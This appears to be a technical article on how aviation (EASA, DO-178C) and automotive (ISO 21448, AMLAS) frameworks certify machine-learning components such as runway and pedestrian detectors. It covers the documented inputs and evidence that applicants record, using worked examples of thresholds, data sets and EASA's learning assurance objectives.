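# Certifying learned components in aircraft and cars: what EASA and ISO 21448 accept as documented input and evidence

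## How aircraft and cars are approved, and why learned components do not fit

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the processing that runs it. Engineers use learned components for tasks that are hard to program by hand, especially recognising objects in camera images. Aircraft and car makers want them in functions where an error can kill people, but both industries work under approval systems developed around software written by hand. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing guidance for these components. The main reference for cars is ISO 21448, an international standard on functions that can cause harm even when nothing in them has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion document on artificial intelligence, followed in 2024.

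A typical aviation case is a runway detector. A camera films the approach, a neural network marks the runway in each image, and the pilots, who still fly the landing, use the result to cross-check their other instruments. EASA studied neural networks for such uses in two projects with the company Daedalean. The first ended with a 104-page report in March 2020, and the second ran until May 2021.

A comparable component in cars is the pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking. It detects people in images from a camera behind the windscreen, and the car brakes by itself if it is about to hit someone and the driver has not reacted. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car does not brake, and if it reports one who is not there, the car may brake hard in moving traffic.

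### Aircraft: rules, accepted methods and levels of rigour

Certification is an authority's confirmation that an aircraft design meets the rules. EASA does this in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does it in the United States. The company seeking the certificate, called the applicant, shows how the design meets each applicable rule.

The rules state the required results without prescribing a method. The two that matter most for onboard electronics are 1301 and 1309 in EASA's certification specifications. As *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarizes them, systems should safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. That gives engineers very little to test against, so EASA publishes means of compliance, which are methods it accepts for showing that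 a design meets a rule. An applicant may propose another method, but must then persuade EASA that both the method and the aircraft are acceptable.

Most of the accepted methods are industry standards. The associations SAE International, RTCA and the European body EUROCAE run the committees that write them. Many standards have two numbers because an American and a European body publish them jointly.

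Safety engineers start by listing the ways in which each function could fail and grading each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, following a standard called ARP4761. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) did this in *ML meets aerospace* for ADIMA, a trial system that uses neural networks to recognise which lamps are plugged into an aircraft's computers. Although the device is modest, its possible failures covered all five grades. The table lists their examples for each grade, with the usual development assurance level (DAL) and the probability per flight hour that EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes allows.

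| Effect of the failure | DAL | Allowed probability per flight hour | Example from ADIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | below 10⁻⁹ | Takes another device for a lamp and powers it, with a risk of fire |
| Hazardous | B | below 10⁻⁷ | Finds no lamps at all, so the emergency lighting stays dark |
| Major | C | below 10⁻⁵ | Reports a dead lamp as healthy |
| Minor | D | below 10⁻³, for reference only | Reports a healthy lamp as dead, which brings maintenance forward |
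| No safety effect | E | none | Gets the colour of a lamp wrong |

A failure probability makes sense for a part that wears out, but software does not wear out. A software mistake is present on every flight and takes effect whenever an input triggers it, so aviation engineers do not assign software a failure rate. Instead, they assign it a development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously they must develop and check it. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has 71 objectives at DAL A and 26 at DAL D.

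The ARP4754 standard covers system development. Engineers break the aircraft's functions down into systems and then into single items of software or hardware, and give each item its requirements and its development assurance level (DAL). Two other standards then cover the items themselves, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware. EASA accepts DO-178C through its AMC 20-115D and DO-254 through its AMC 20-152A.

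The software part relies on tracing requirements to code and tests. For example, one requirement may be that the crew gets a warning when the aircraft sinks below a set height. A more detailed requirement specifies which two values the program compares and how often, a few lines of code make the comparison, and a test checks the warning. A reviewer can follow this chain in both directions. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains that tracing both ways ensures that every requirement is implemented in code and every line of code has a documented purpose. As a further check, testers measure coverage by running the tests derived from the requirements and recording which parts of the code those tests never reach. Unreached code indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. At DAL C the tests must reach every statement, and levels B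 and A set stricter requirements for testing the program's decisions.

### Cars: type approval and two ISO standards

In the European Union, and in many other countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs type approval before it may sell a new model. It submits sample vehicles and a file of documents to a national approval authority. A technical service, a test organisation designated by the authority, checks them against a long list of separate regulations for braking, lighting and so on. If the vehicle passes, the authority approves the type, and the manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds conforms to that type. In the United States, instead of seeking approval, manufacturers declare for themselves that their cars meet the federal standards. The road safety agency tests cars already on sale and can order recalls.

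UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in passenger cars, and its tests include runs towards a dummy that crosses the car's path at walking pace. A detector can pass those runs and still miss a child who steps out from behind a van in the rain. Probably no affordable set of track tests could rule out such a miss.

The ISO standards are voluntary, and a manufacturer does not need a certificate against them to sell a car in Europe. But for complex electronics, the UN regulations require the manufacturer to disclose its safety concept to an assessor, and manufacturers usually use the standards to build that concept. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448. A court deciding whether a manufacturer took enough care will probably consider the standards too.

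ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a flipped memory cell, a corroded connector or a programmer's mistake in a calculation. It assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functions that can be unsafe even when everything works as intended. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can lead to a hazard.

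ISO 26262 covers failures caused by faults, such as a car that fails to brake because the cable of its pedestrian detector's camera has come loose. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a network that fails to recognise a man in a dark coat at dusk even though the camera, cable, chip and program are all in order. The boundary is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but gives them a separate standard because they call for different measures. ISO 21448 singles out machine learning as an area where they matter. It covers emergency intervention systems but not airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have methods they trust.

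Aviation has no separate standard for hazards that arise without a failure. Rule 1309 covers them in principle, since a system that misreads the runway is not performing its intended function, even if nothing has broken. In practice, aviation has relied on requirements. If people write down completely and correctly what the software must do, and the software does exactly that, there is little chance that it will work as specified and still be inadequate. This approach depends on someone being able to write those requirements.

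### What training puts in place of a specification

Nobody can write complete requirements for a runway detector. Vidot and colleagues point out that neither text nor models can define every way a runway may look through different sensors, in different weather and light. Developers therefore collect images, perhaps millions of them, and hope that the data will complete the requirements. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), in *EUROCAE WG114*, use pedestrian detection as their example of a task too hard to specify.

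In supervised learning, people first attach the right answer to each image, here the position of the runway. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, and the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Write f(x; θ) for the answer that the network gives to an image x when its weights are θ. Training begins with random weights and looks at the average error over n labelled images,

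(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ),

where yᵢ is the right answer for image xᵢ and ℓ measures how far off the network was. A program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this average, and repeats the step many thousands of times. In the applications that aviation authorities consider at present, training ends before the component goes aboard and the weights stay fixed from then on.

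Developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They fit the weights to the training set. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the network, for instance versions with more or fewer layers. The test set they keep out of both steps, so that it can show how the finished network does on images that had no part in making it. Without this separation the results flatter the network: one with millions of weights can come close to memorising its training images, and a team that keeps going back to the same test set begins to fit the network to that as well. (Safety engineers use "validation" for something else, the check that the requirements themselves are right.)

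Safety depends on the component's error over all the images it could receive in service. Engineers cannot compute this error, but they can estimate it with a test set. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble those in service.

### Where the trace breaks

A trained network still has source code, usually a few short loops that multiply and add. Each line traces to a requirement such as "multiply the input by the weight matrix". In a runway detector, none of these requirements concerns runways. The network detects runways because of the values of its weights, and Vidot and colleagues explain that no one can link these values to the functional requirements. An engineer looking for the weights that detect runways at dusk will generally not find a separate group that does so.

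Tracing between requirements and code showed that every requirement was implemented and that all the code was there for a reason. With a learned network, losing the second assurance may be worse, because the network could have learned to find runways partly from the green of the grass beside them, and no reviewer would find a line of code to remove.

Coverage measurement also breaks down. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100 per cent of the code, because the calculation runs through the same steps for every image. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the DO-178C objectives for DAL C one at a time for a deep neural network that reads the signs beside runways. It finds no relevant measure of detailed requirements coverage for the network, and it omits statement coverage because the figure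 would not represent anything. Engineers can still meet other objectives, such as analysing how data and control pass between the parts of the program, in the traditional way.

A runway detector with fixed weights will normally give the same answer to the same image every time, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs of such models are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI governance can learn from aviation, says that DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output, and that a system that samples its outputs breaks this assumption. That is true of chatbots but hardly applies to the detector. The paper makes a stronger point when it quotes EASA's work with Daedalean, which says that the link between requirements and implementation has become statistical. The detector may get a new image wrong, and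 it will then get that image wrong on every flight. Finding such errors requires testing with different images, because repeating a test on the same image gives the same result.

If images serve as the specification in place of requirements, a network that reproduces a flaw in the images still meets the specification, and a set of images with no snow-covered runways counts as correct. Someone therefore has to state the component's intended operating conditions (its operational design domain) independently of the data, so that others can check the data against those conditions.

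### The statement of concerns

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. By early 2021 it had more than 500 engineers and researchers, including some from the authorities. Its first publication was a 61-page gap analysis, issued on 30 April 2021 as AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the existing system, software and hardware standards, assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development, and sets out what a new standard would need. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee found the existing standards inadequate and concluded that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance.

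Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, sort the report's findings into six concerns. The most general is that current standards do not provide for specifications made of data or for probabilistic design techniques. A closely related concern is that data-driven development affects requirements capture, tracing and any explicit description of the design. The third is that incomplete, incorrect or unrepresentative training data can lead to unintended behaviour. The fourth is unintended behaviour itself, which is harder to predict and to catch with the usual checks. Another is that designers and users may be unable to explain what a network does.

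The sixth concern, integration with conventional systems, gets less attention than it deserves. A conventional flight computer is designed to receive values from neighbouring units that are either correct or flagged as invalid. A runway detector is usually correct, but its wrong values may carry no flag. Everything downstream, including safety analysis, monitoring and data recording, has to allow for these unflagged errors.

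The committee's remedy leaves ARP4754, DO-178C and DO-254 unchanged and adds a layer for the learned component between the system and its items. The standard for this layer, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983, has been delayed. In February 2021, Gabreau and colleagues presented a plan to publish the first issue in 2022. By August 2025, the target was June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gives a later target of the end of 2026. A first ballot at SAE alone had drawn about 1,800 comments.

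An applicant who does not want to wait can agree on a method with the authority for a single project. Collins Aerospace did so for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, in which a compact neural network replaces a heavier calculation. The function is only advisory and is assigned DAL D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom is from Collins, the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, a description of the training data and how it was collected and curated, the training procedure with its tools and settings, and the results of tests against the requirements. The FAA did not relax its rigour for the network, and it approved a means of compliance that uses these records to provide the evidence that tracing to the weights could not.

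## What a documented assurance input is

Collins Aerospace gave the FAA two kinds of records for its altitude network: a description of the intended operating conditions, which the engineers had settled on and worked from, and the results of their tests. A reviewer who doubts a test result can repeat the test, but that will not reveal a mistake in the operating conditions, because the second test starts from the same description. A starting point like this therefore needs its own check. "Documented assurance input" is a recent name for such a starting point.

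### Where the phrase comes from

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) seem to have introduced the term "documented assurance input" in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Their method, developed at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, computes an operational design domain from recorded data. They call it fully automatic "given documented assurance inputs", and a footnote gives the example of each sensor's recording resolution. Engineers must take this value from the recording system's specification and may not adjust it to improve the method's scores. The paper does not formally define the term. Generalising from its usage, a documented assurance input is a definition, value, data record or decision that an assurance method takes as given, and that someone has recorded with its source and justification.

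EASA does not define "documented assurance input". Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024) has about a dozen pages of definitions, but no entry for assurance inputs, evidence, artefacts or life-cycle data. The vocabulary may still change, since EASA (2026) put a proposed Issue 03 out for comment until 12 August. ISO 21448 does not seem to use the phrase.

Several older terms have a similar meaning. DO-178C uses "life-cycle data" for everything a software project writes down, from plans to test results. The ISO standards for road vehicles use "work products" for the documents that result from following a clause, and ISO 26262 also lists the earlier work products that engineers need before they start on a clause. *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh S and Upadhyay, 2023), a set of guidelines for the American carmakers' research council, uses "artefacts" for what carmaker and supplier hand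 each other. The carmaker provides requirements and a description of the vehicle function, and the supplier returns test results and details of its data and network. All these terms describe files, but none indicates whether a file holds a starting point or a finding.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to that distinction. It describes a University of York scheme for building the safety case of a learned component. In AMLAS argument diagrams, an artefact appears either as context in which a claim holds or as evidence for the claim.

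### Inputs, computed values and evidence

Values that engineers compute from data fall between inputs and evidence, and people easily mistake them for decisions. Suppose the runway detector gives each possible runway a confidence score between 0 and 1 and reports only those that score at least τ. The input is the applicant's decision, based on the safety assessment, that the detector may miss a share β of at most 1 per cent of visible runways, an illustrative figure.

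The engineers now run the detector on n = 2,000 validation images, each showing one runway, and note the score sᵢ that each runway receives. They choose the highest cut-off for which

(number of runways with sᵢ < τ) / n ≤ β.

Up to 20 runways may fall below the cut-off, so τ is the 21st lowest score, say 0.62. This value is calculated from β and the images, not chosen directly. The detector then misses 60 runways in 5,000 fresh test images, and this 1.2 per cent miss rate is unfavourable evidence.

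For β, a reviewer asks who chose it and why. Anyone with the images can recompute τ. For the 1.2 per cent, the reviewer checks how the engineers ran the test and where the images came from. Christensen and colleagues divide their method the same way. A budget for wrongly excluded operating conditions is an input, a threshold calibrated to that budget is a computed value, and they describe the resulting domain as "one reproducible evidence artifact within a broader safety case".

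Once the project adopts the 0.62 cut-off, it becomes an input for whoever writes the flight software. EASA's rule for such cases covers "derived requirements", which arise during the learning process and do not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. The applicant has to validate them and pass them back to the system engineers and safety assessors. Otherwise, a number from a training run could become part of the aircraft's design even though nobody responsible for the aircraft had seen it.

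### Kinds of input

Safety requirements and targets come from the safety assessment of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the tolerable level of risk from an existing system's performance, from a standard, or from people who know the setting well. Domain definitions give the limits of the operational design domain, such as ranges of altitude, visibility and time of day.

Data provenance and sensor metadata record where each image came from and what equipment made it. The sample camera specification in *DL-SPICE* requires detection of vehicles up to 100 metres away, in light as low as 0.1 lux, with motion blur under 20 pixels. These figures determine which images make a fair test. An image with 30 pixels of blur is outside the specification, so failing to detect a vehicle in it doesn't show whether the component meets its requirements.

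Labelling rules define what counts as the right answer. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a rule that places a pedestrian's position at the edge of the body nearest the road. They also cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote.

Acceptance thresholds are pass marks, such as a requirement that a detector place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position. Expert decisions supply values that no rule sets. For example, DLR's method needs a limit on how closely a condition known to be outside the domain may resemble the conditions inside it. Development assurance levels don't prescribe this number, so Christensen and colleagues label the limit a "documented assurance decision". The label is useful because it lets a reviewer see that a person chose the value and can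 be asked about it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS follows a learned component from the system's safety requirements to its installation, and labels each artefact with a letter so that later stages can refer to it. It mainly covers supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service. The table leaves out the argument template that each stage takes as input and the completed argument it produces.

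| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Allocated safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can measure a model against; results of validating them |
| 3. Data | Measurable safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; data generation log; validation results |
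| 4. Learning | Measurable safety requirements; development and internal test data | Trained model; development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Measurable safety requirements; verification data; model | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of system and environment; model; operational scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour |

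In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to a self-driving car's stop-sign detector. They start with the tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and the number of signs a car meets over that distance. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the car can tolerate a miss in some of them. From this they derive a requirement to detect the sign correctly in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. The 80-metre distance depends on assumptions about the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. They also require false detections in under 1 per cent of frames and a reported position within 1.2 metres of the true one.

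In the second stage they turn all this into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false alarms and how accurately the network draws a box round each sign. Engineers measure that accuracy by dividing the area shared by the drawn and labelled boxes by the total area the two boxes cover. Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the score by showing that a box that fails it also breaks the 1.2-metre requirement. For safety, they would need to show the converse, that a box that breaks the 1.2-metre requirement also fails the score.

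This is hard to show. Suppose the car judged distance from the size of the box alone, and engineers accepted an overlap of 0.5, a common limit. A correctly centred box with 71 per cent of the right width and height would just pass, but the car would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres would require an overlap of about 0.97, or another sensor to measure the distance.

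The data stage gives an example of how a team can justify a compromise. The car is meant for British roads, but the images came from Germany and from a different camera. The team has to remove signs that do not apply in Britain, and argues that the two cameras have identical resolution and perform comparably. The resolution is easy to check, but comparable performance would need measurements, since two cameras with the same number of pixels can perform very differently in glare. The images also included too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images of it.

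During learning, the developers record why they chose a type of network and how they selected one version of it. A verification team then tests that version on data the developers have never seen, including hard cases such as half-hidden signs in fog and low light. In an illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 once simulated fog passes a level of 0.5. That result supports the safety claim only if fog on the road stays below 0.5, so someone has to estimate the expected fog level and justify the estimate. In the last stage, engineers install the model and test the whole system in operational scenarios.

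AMLAS and EASA differ on the final test data. EASA wants the training, validation and test sets each to be complete and representative. Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete, because its purpose is to find failures. A miss rate measured on deliberately hard images does not estimate the miss rate in service. The record of a test set should therefore state whether the set was used to find failures or to estimate performance in service.

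AMLAS also relies on a major input that it doesn't verify, the requirements for the component. Its opening argument assumes that the system's safety process has identified them correctly, and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. If the assumption is false, the component can be unsafe even if all six stages succeed.

### Tests for an input

No single standard seems to give a checklist for inputs, but these sources can be combined to make one. The most basic requirement is a known origin. EASA asks applicants to be able to determine where data came from and to trace it through every later operation. For data from outside the company, the applicant may name a later point in the chain as the origin, provided it explains what happened to the data before then.

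An input also needs a written justification. In AMLAS, this includes a report explaining why the data requirements are sufficient. Hawkins and colleagues want any compromise, such as using images from a similar but not identical vehicle, recorded in the log with a reason. A good reason is one that a reviewer could check and find false, which rules out "expert judgement" on its own.

Engineers should settle the input before they see the result. EASA warns of "a posteriori justification" and confirmation bias when applicants check whether their data are representative, and tells them to set the requirements for choosing a technique first. This is hard to reconcile with how people build networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between the repeated loops of machine learning and aviation standards that expect finished documents at each phase. A team will revise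 its labelling rules after seeing the network's first mistakes, and it should. It can record the change and the reason for it, then test on images that played no part in prompting the change.

EASA asks for strict version control of models, so that only tested and approved ones enter service. The inputs need it just as much, because a test report is valid only for the versions of the domain definition, labels and thresholds used in the test.

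Each input should trace to a requirement. EASA applies this to the operational design domain by having the applicant trace its parameters, where applicable, to those of the whole system's operating conditions. An input that serves no requirement is, like unreached code, a sign that either the input is unnecessary or a requirement is missing.

Someone other than the author should review the input. EASA wants experts in both the surrounding system and the component to review the domain's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. Hawkins and colleagues would make development and verification more independent of each other for more critical models, up to assigning them to separate teams or organisations.

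Finally, the record should state what happens if the input is wrong. Christensen and colleagues do this for recording resolution. If the stated value is too coarse, the method merges distinct flight conditions, and if it is too fine, the method keeps duplicates that add no information. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, has a similar checklist for a different kind of input, the components and tools that go into a piece of software. The checklist records the version, the assessor and the date, as well as how a tool might malfunction, how severe the effect would be and whether anyone would notice. The last question probably matters most, since an error that nobody would notice in testing has to be caught in review.

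### How inputs fail

The best-known failure is tuning a threshold on the test set. In the runway example, the detector missed 60 of 5,000 test runways but would have passed with 50 misses. The team could lower τ until only 50 of those runways fall below it. The report would then show a miss rate of 1 per cent, but only because the team chose τ to produce that result.

The same thing can happen without anyone touching the cut-off. Suppose the team retrains the network 20 times, and every version has a true miss rate of 1.2 per cent. Chance alone gives each version a probability of about 11 per cent of missing 50 runways or fewer. If the versions erred independently, the probability that at least one of them passes would be

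1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Real versions share many of their errors, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 11 per cent. This is why developers don't see the verification data under AMLAS. EASA expects strictly independent data sets for highly critical components, but suggests that less critical ones might be allowed some overlap between training and test data.

Other failures come from recording errors. A temperature of 40 degrees Fahrenheit may enter the data as 40 degrees Celsius. EASA calls such a value an inlier. It is wrong but within the permitted range, so a range check does not catch it. A domain definition can also omit a parameter. If it lists weather and light but not whether a runway is open, an image of a closed runway with a large cross painted on it counts as an ordinary case. EASA calls such data, which lie inside the domain only because of the missing parameter,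 novelty.

A missing requirement can do as much harm as a wrong one. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, trained on data in which 93.6 per cent of the patients were male. They argue that the developers should have explicitly required balance between the sexes, since the hospitals would use the model for women too.

### The inputs of the runway detector

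The table applies all this to the runway detector. Every value in it is illustrative.

| Input | Source | Use | What breaks if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per cent of visible runways missed | System safety assessment | Pass mark for the test | If too lax, pilots lose their cross-check more often than the assessment assumed |
| Use from 3 km before the runway | Pilots' procedures | Selects images for training and test | If pilots rely on it from 5 km, no test covers the first 2 km |
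| Daylight, visibility above 5 km, no snow on the runway | Decision by pilots and engineers | Bounds the domain and the limits in the flight manual | If crews use it in snow, the test results do not apply |
| Camera points 3 degrees below the aircraft's axis | Installation drawing | Turns a place in the image into a direction | An error of 1 degree shifts a runway 3 km away by about 52 metres |
| Airport, date and flight for every image | Recording log | Keeps all images from one approach in the same data set | Near-identical images land in training and test, and the miss rate looks too low |
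| Mark the corners of the paved surface, even where cloud hides them | Labelling manual, reviewed by pilots | Supplies the right answers | If some labellers mark the painted landing threshold instead, the network learns a mixture of the two |
| Overlap of at least 0.8 with the labelled outline | Largest position error the cross-check can tolerate | Decides whether a detection counts as correct | If too low, badly placed outlines count as successes |

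The cut-off of 0.62 is not in the table because the engineers compute it from the 1 per cent target and the validation images. Most of the errors in the last column would not make a test fail. If all the labellers made the same mistake, for example, the network would learn it and its output would still match the test labels. No test that measures position within the image would detect a wrong camera angle. Engineers would find that error only by comparing the detector's output in flight with the surveyed position of a runway.

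## What EASA asks an applicant to show for a learned component

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA lists the inputs an applicant should record for a learned component and the evidence to produce from them. Each item is a numbered objective that begins "the applicant should". Many come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, a method EASA expects to accept once it has formal rules. EASA had no such rules in early December 2026, and it describes the objectives as usable but neither definitive nor detailed.

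### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The current edition of the concept paper is Issue 02, from March 2024, and EASA applies it project by project. EASA and the applicant may write a certification review item, which records how they will handle a question that the existing specifications leave open. EASA may also set a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already worked this way with several manufacturers and suppliers, and they expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has also drafted a special condition, *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*. It draws on EASA's framework because the CAA considers the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for such systems.

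EASA is developing formal rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025, it published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. These cover both supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. At that time, EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will adapt the general specifications to each field of aviation.

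The first proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that the European Commission has to take these requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI, but they do not bind aircraft makers directly. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for the task, lists 17 regulations and sets of rules that EASA intends to amend, from aircrew licensing to ground handling.

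The AI Act has changed since EASA published its proposal. Ten days after the proposal, the Council received the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which contained amendments to both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave its final approval in June 2026. EASA may therefore have to adjust its text.

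EASA published Proposed Issue 03, the next edition of its concept paper, on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules) and systems that act with little or no human involvement. EASA still lists this edition as a proposal. The rulemaking task builds on Issue 02, so an applicant should work from that edition, though its numbering may change. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* showed EASA moving over-reliance on the system from the ethics objectives to the human factors objectives.

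### From a V to a W

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left arm leads down from the requirements for the aircraft to those for a single item, and the right arm leads back up through tests of the item, the system and the aircraft. The V has no step for gathering data and training a network, which a team must do before it has anything to implement. In their first joint project, EASA and Daedalean therefore connected two Vs to form a W. One V covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained model, and the other covers putting that model into the aircraft's software or hardware and checking it again there.

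*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) corrects an impression the 2020 report could give, that developers use the test images while still choosing between networks. That choice belongs to the training step. Developers may try several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because doing so can invalidate their conclusions about new data.

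EASA calls the activities along the W learning assurance. These activities should give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in learning, and that the component meets its requirements. The component should also work on unseen data (generalisation) and under disturbance or in adverse conditions (robustness). Issue 02 has 46 numbered objectives for learning assurance, in four groups: requirements (DA), data management (DM), learning (LM) and implementation (IMP). Further groups cover the concept of operations (CO), classification (CL) and safety assessment (SA). EASA rarely prescribes document titles, so the table describes the documents by content.

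| Step | Objectives | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations and safety assessment | CO-01 to CO-06, CL-01, SA-01 to SA-03 | Concept of operations, functional analysis, AI level with reasons, safety assessment |
| Requirements for the component | DA-01 to DA-09 | Learning assurance plan, requirements, domain parameters, data quality requirements, outline design |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Three data sets, history of every operation on them, results of checks |
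| Preparation for training | LM-01 to LM-04 | Model architecture, learning requirements, generalisation bounds |
| Training | LM-05 to LM-07 | Training curves, validation results, effects of any later optimisation |
| Verification of the trained model | LM-08 to LM-15 | Test results, stability and robustness results, final model description |
| Implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Implementation requirements, list of conversions, software and hardware records |
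| Verification on the target computer and integration | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Comparison with the trained model, integration test results |
| Independent verification | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Confirmation that the data and tests were sufficient |
| Verification of the component's requirements | DA-10 | A result for every requirement |

### Purpose, AI level and requirements

The concept of operations describes who uses the system, for what purpose and under which conditions. For the runway detector, it would name the pilots as users (CO-01), state their task as cross-checking the other instruments on approach (CO-02), and define the system as, say, the camera, the computer and the display (CO-03). The main document (CO-04) adds scenarios of use and the operating conditions of the whole system. EASA wants some scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected, so an assessor should find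 one in which the detector marks a taxiway as the runway, with a description of what the pilots do next. EASA suggests that authorities also ask applicants, in early talks, what the system should not be used for.

Under CL-01, the applicant assigns an AI level based on who decides and who acts. At Level 1A, the system adds to the information people have, and at Level 1B it helps them choose between options. At Level 2A, it can decide and act by itself, but a person directs it and can override every decision. At Level 2B, it shares authority with the person and can redistribute tasks during the flight. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3 systems, which have most or all of the authority.

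The runway detector is at Level 1A. It would be at 1B if it advised the pilots whether to land or go around, and at 2A if it carried out that choice under their full oversight. If the level is in doubt, the applicant has to assume the higher one.

The safety assessment (SA-01) includes several steps that conventional software does not need. The applicant chooses a measure of the component's performance, analyses the sources of uncertainty in its output, and works out what happens when it receives an input from outside its intended conditions. An assessor can then check that later test reports use the chosen measure. This check matters because a runway detector may have a good average score and still miss too many runways.

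The applicant next provides a learning assurance plan (DA-01) that sets out how it will meet the remaining objectives. The requirements for the component (DA-02) cover safety, security, function, operation and interfaces. DA-03 covers the parameters of the operational design domain, and DA-04 covers the data quality requirements. One of these requirements is that the data still apply to the period of use, so images taken before an airport moved its landing threshold would fail.

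DA-05 covers how data is processed before it reaches the network. If the team brightens dark images before training, the aircraft has to brighten dark images in flight the same way, and an assessor can compare the two procedures. After outlining the design (DA-06), the applicant validates all these requirements (DA-07). The rule on derived requirements, in DA-08 and DA-09, applies to values such as the detector's 0.62 cut-off.

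### Data and training

The applicant identifies its data sources (DM-01), checks the labels (DM-02), and defines and documents each preparation step (DM-03 to DM-05). Preparation can change what the data mean. For example, EASA mentions that developers usually fill a missing value with the average of the others. That may be harmless for one missing radar position on a straight flight path, but in a turn it could produce a position the aircraft never occupied.

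Under DM-06, the applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets, and DM-07 covers the checks on them. EASA expects the applicant to be able to reproduce every operation, so an assessor could pick a test image and trace it back to the original recording. EASA also wants real data in the test set where possible, supplemented by synthetic data, for instance for conditions at the edge of what the aircraft can fly.

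For safety-related uses, the test set should share no data points with the other sets. This condition is weak if taken literally, because near-identical frames from the same landing approach count as different data points. An assessor should also ask whether the sets share flights or airports.

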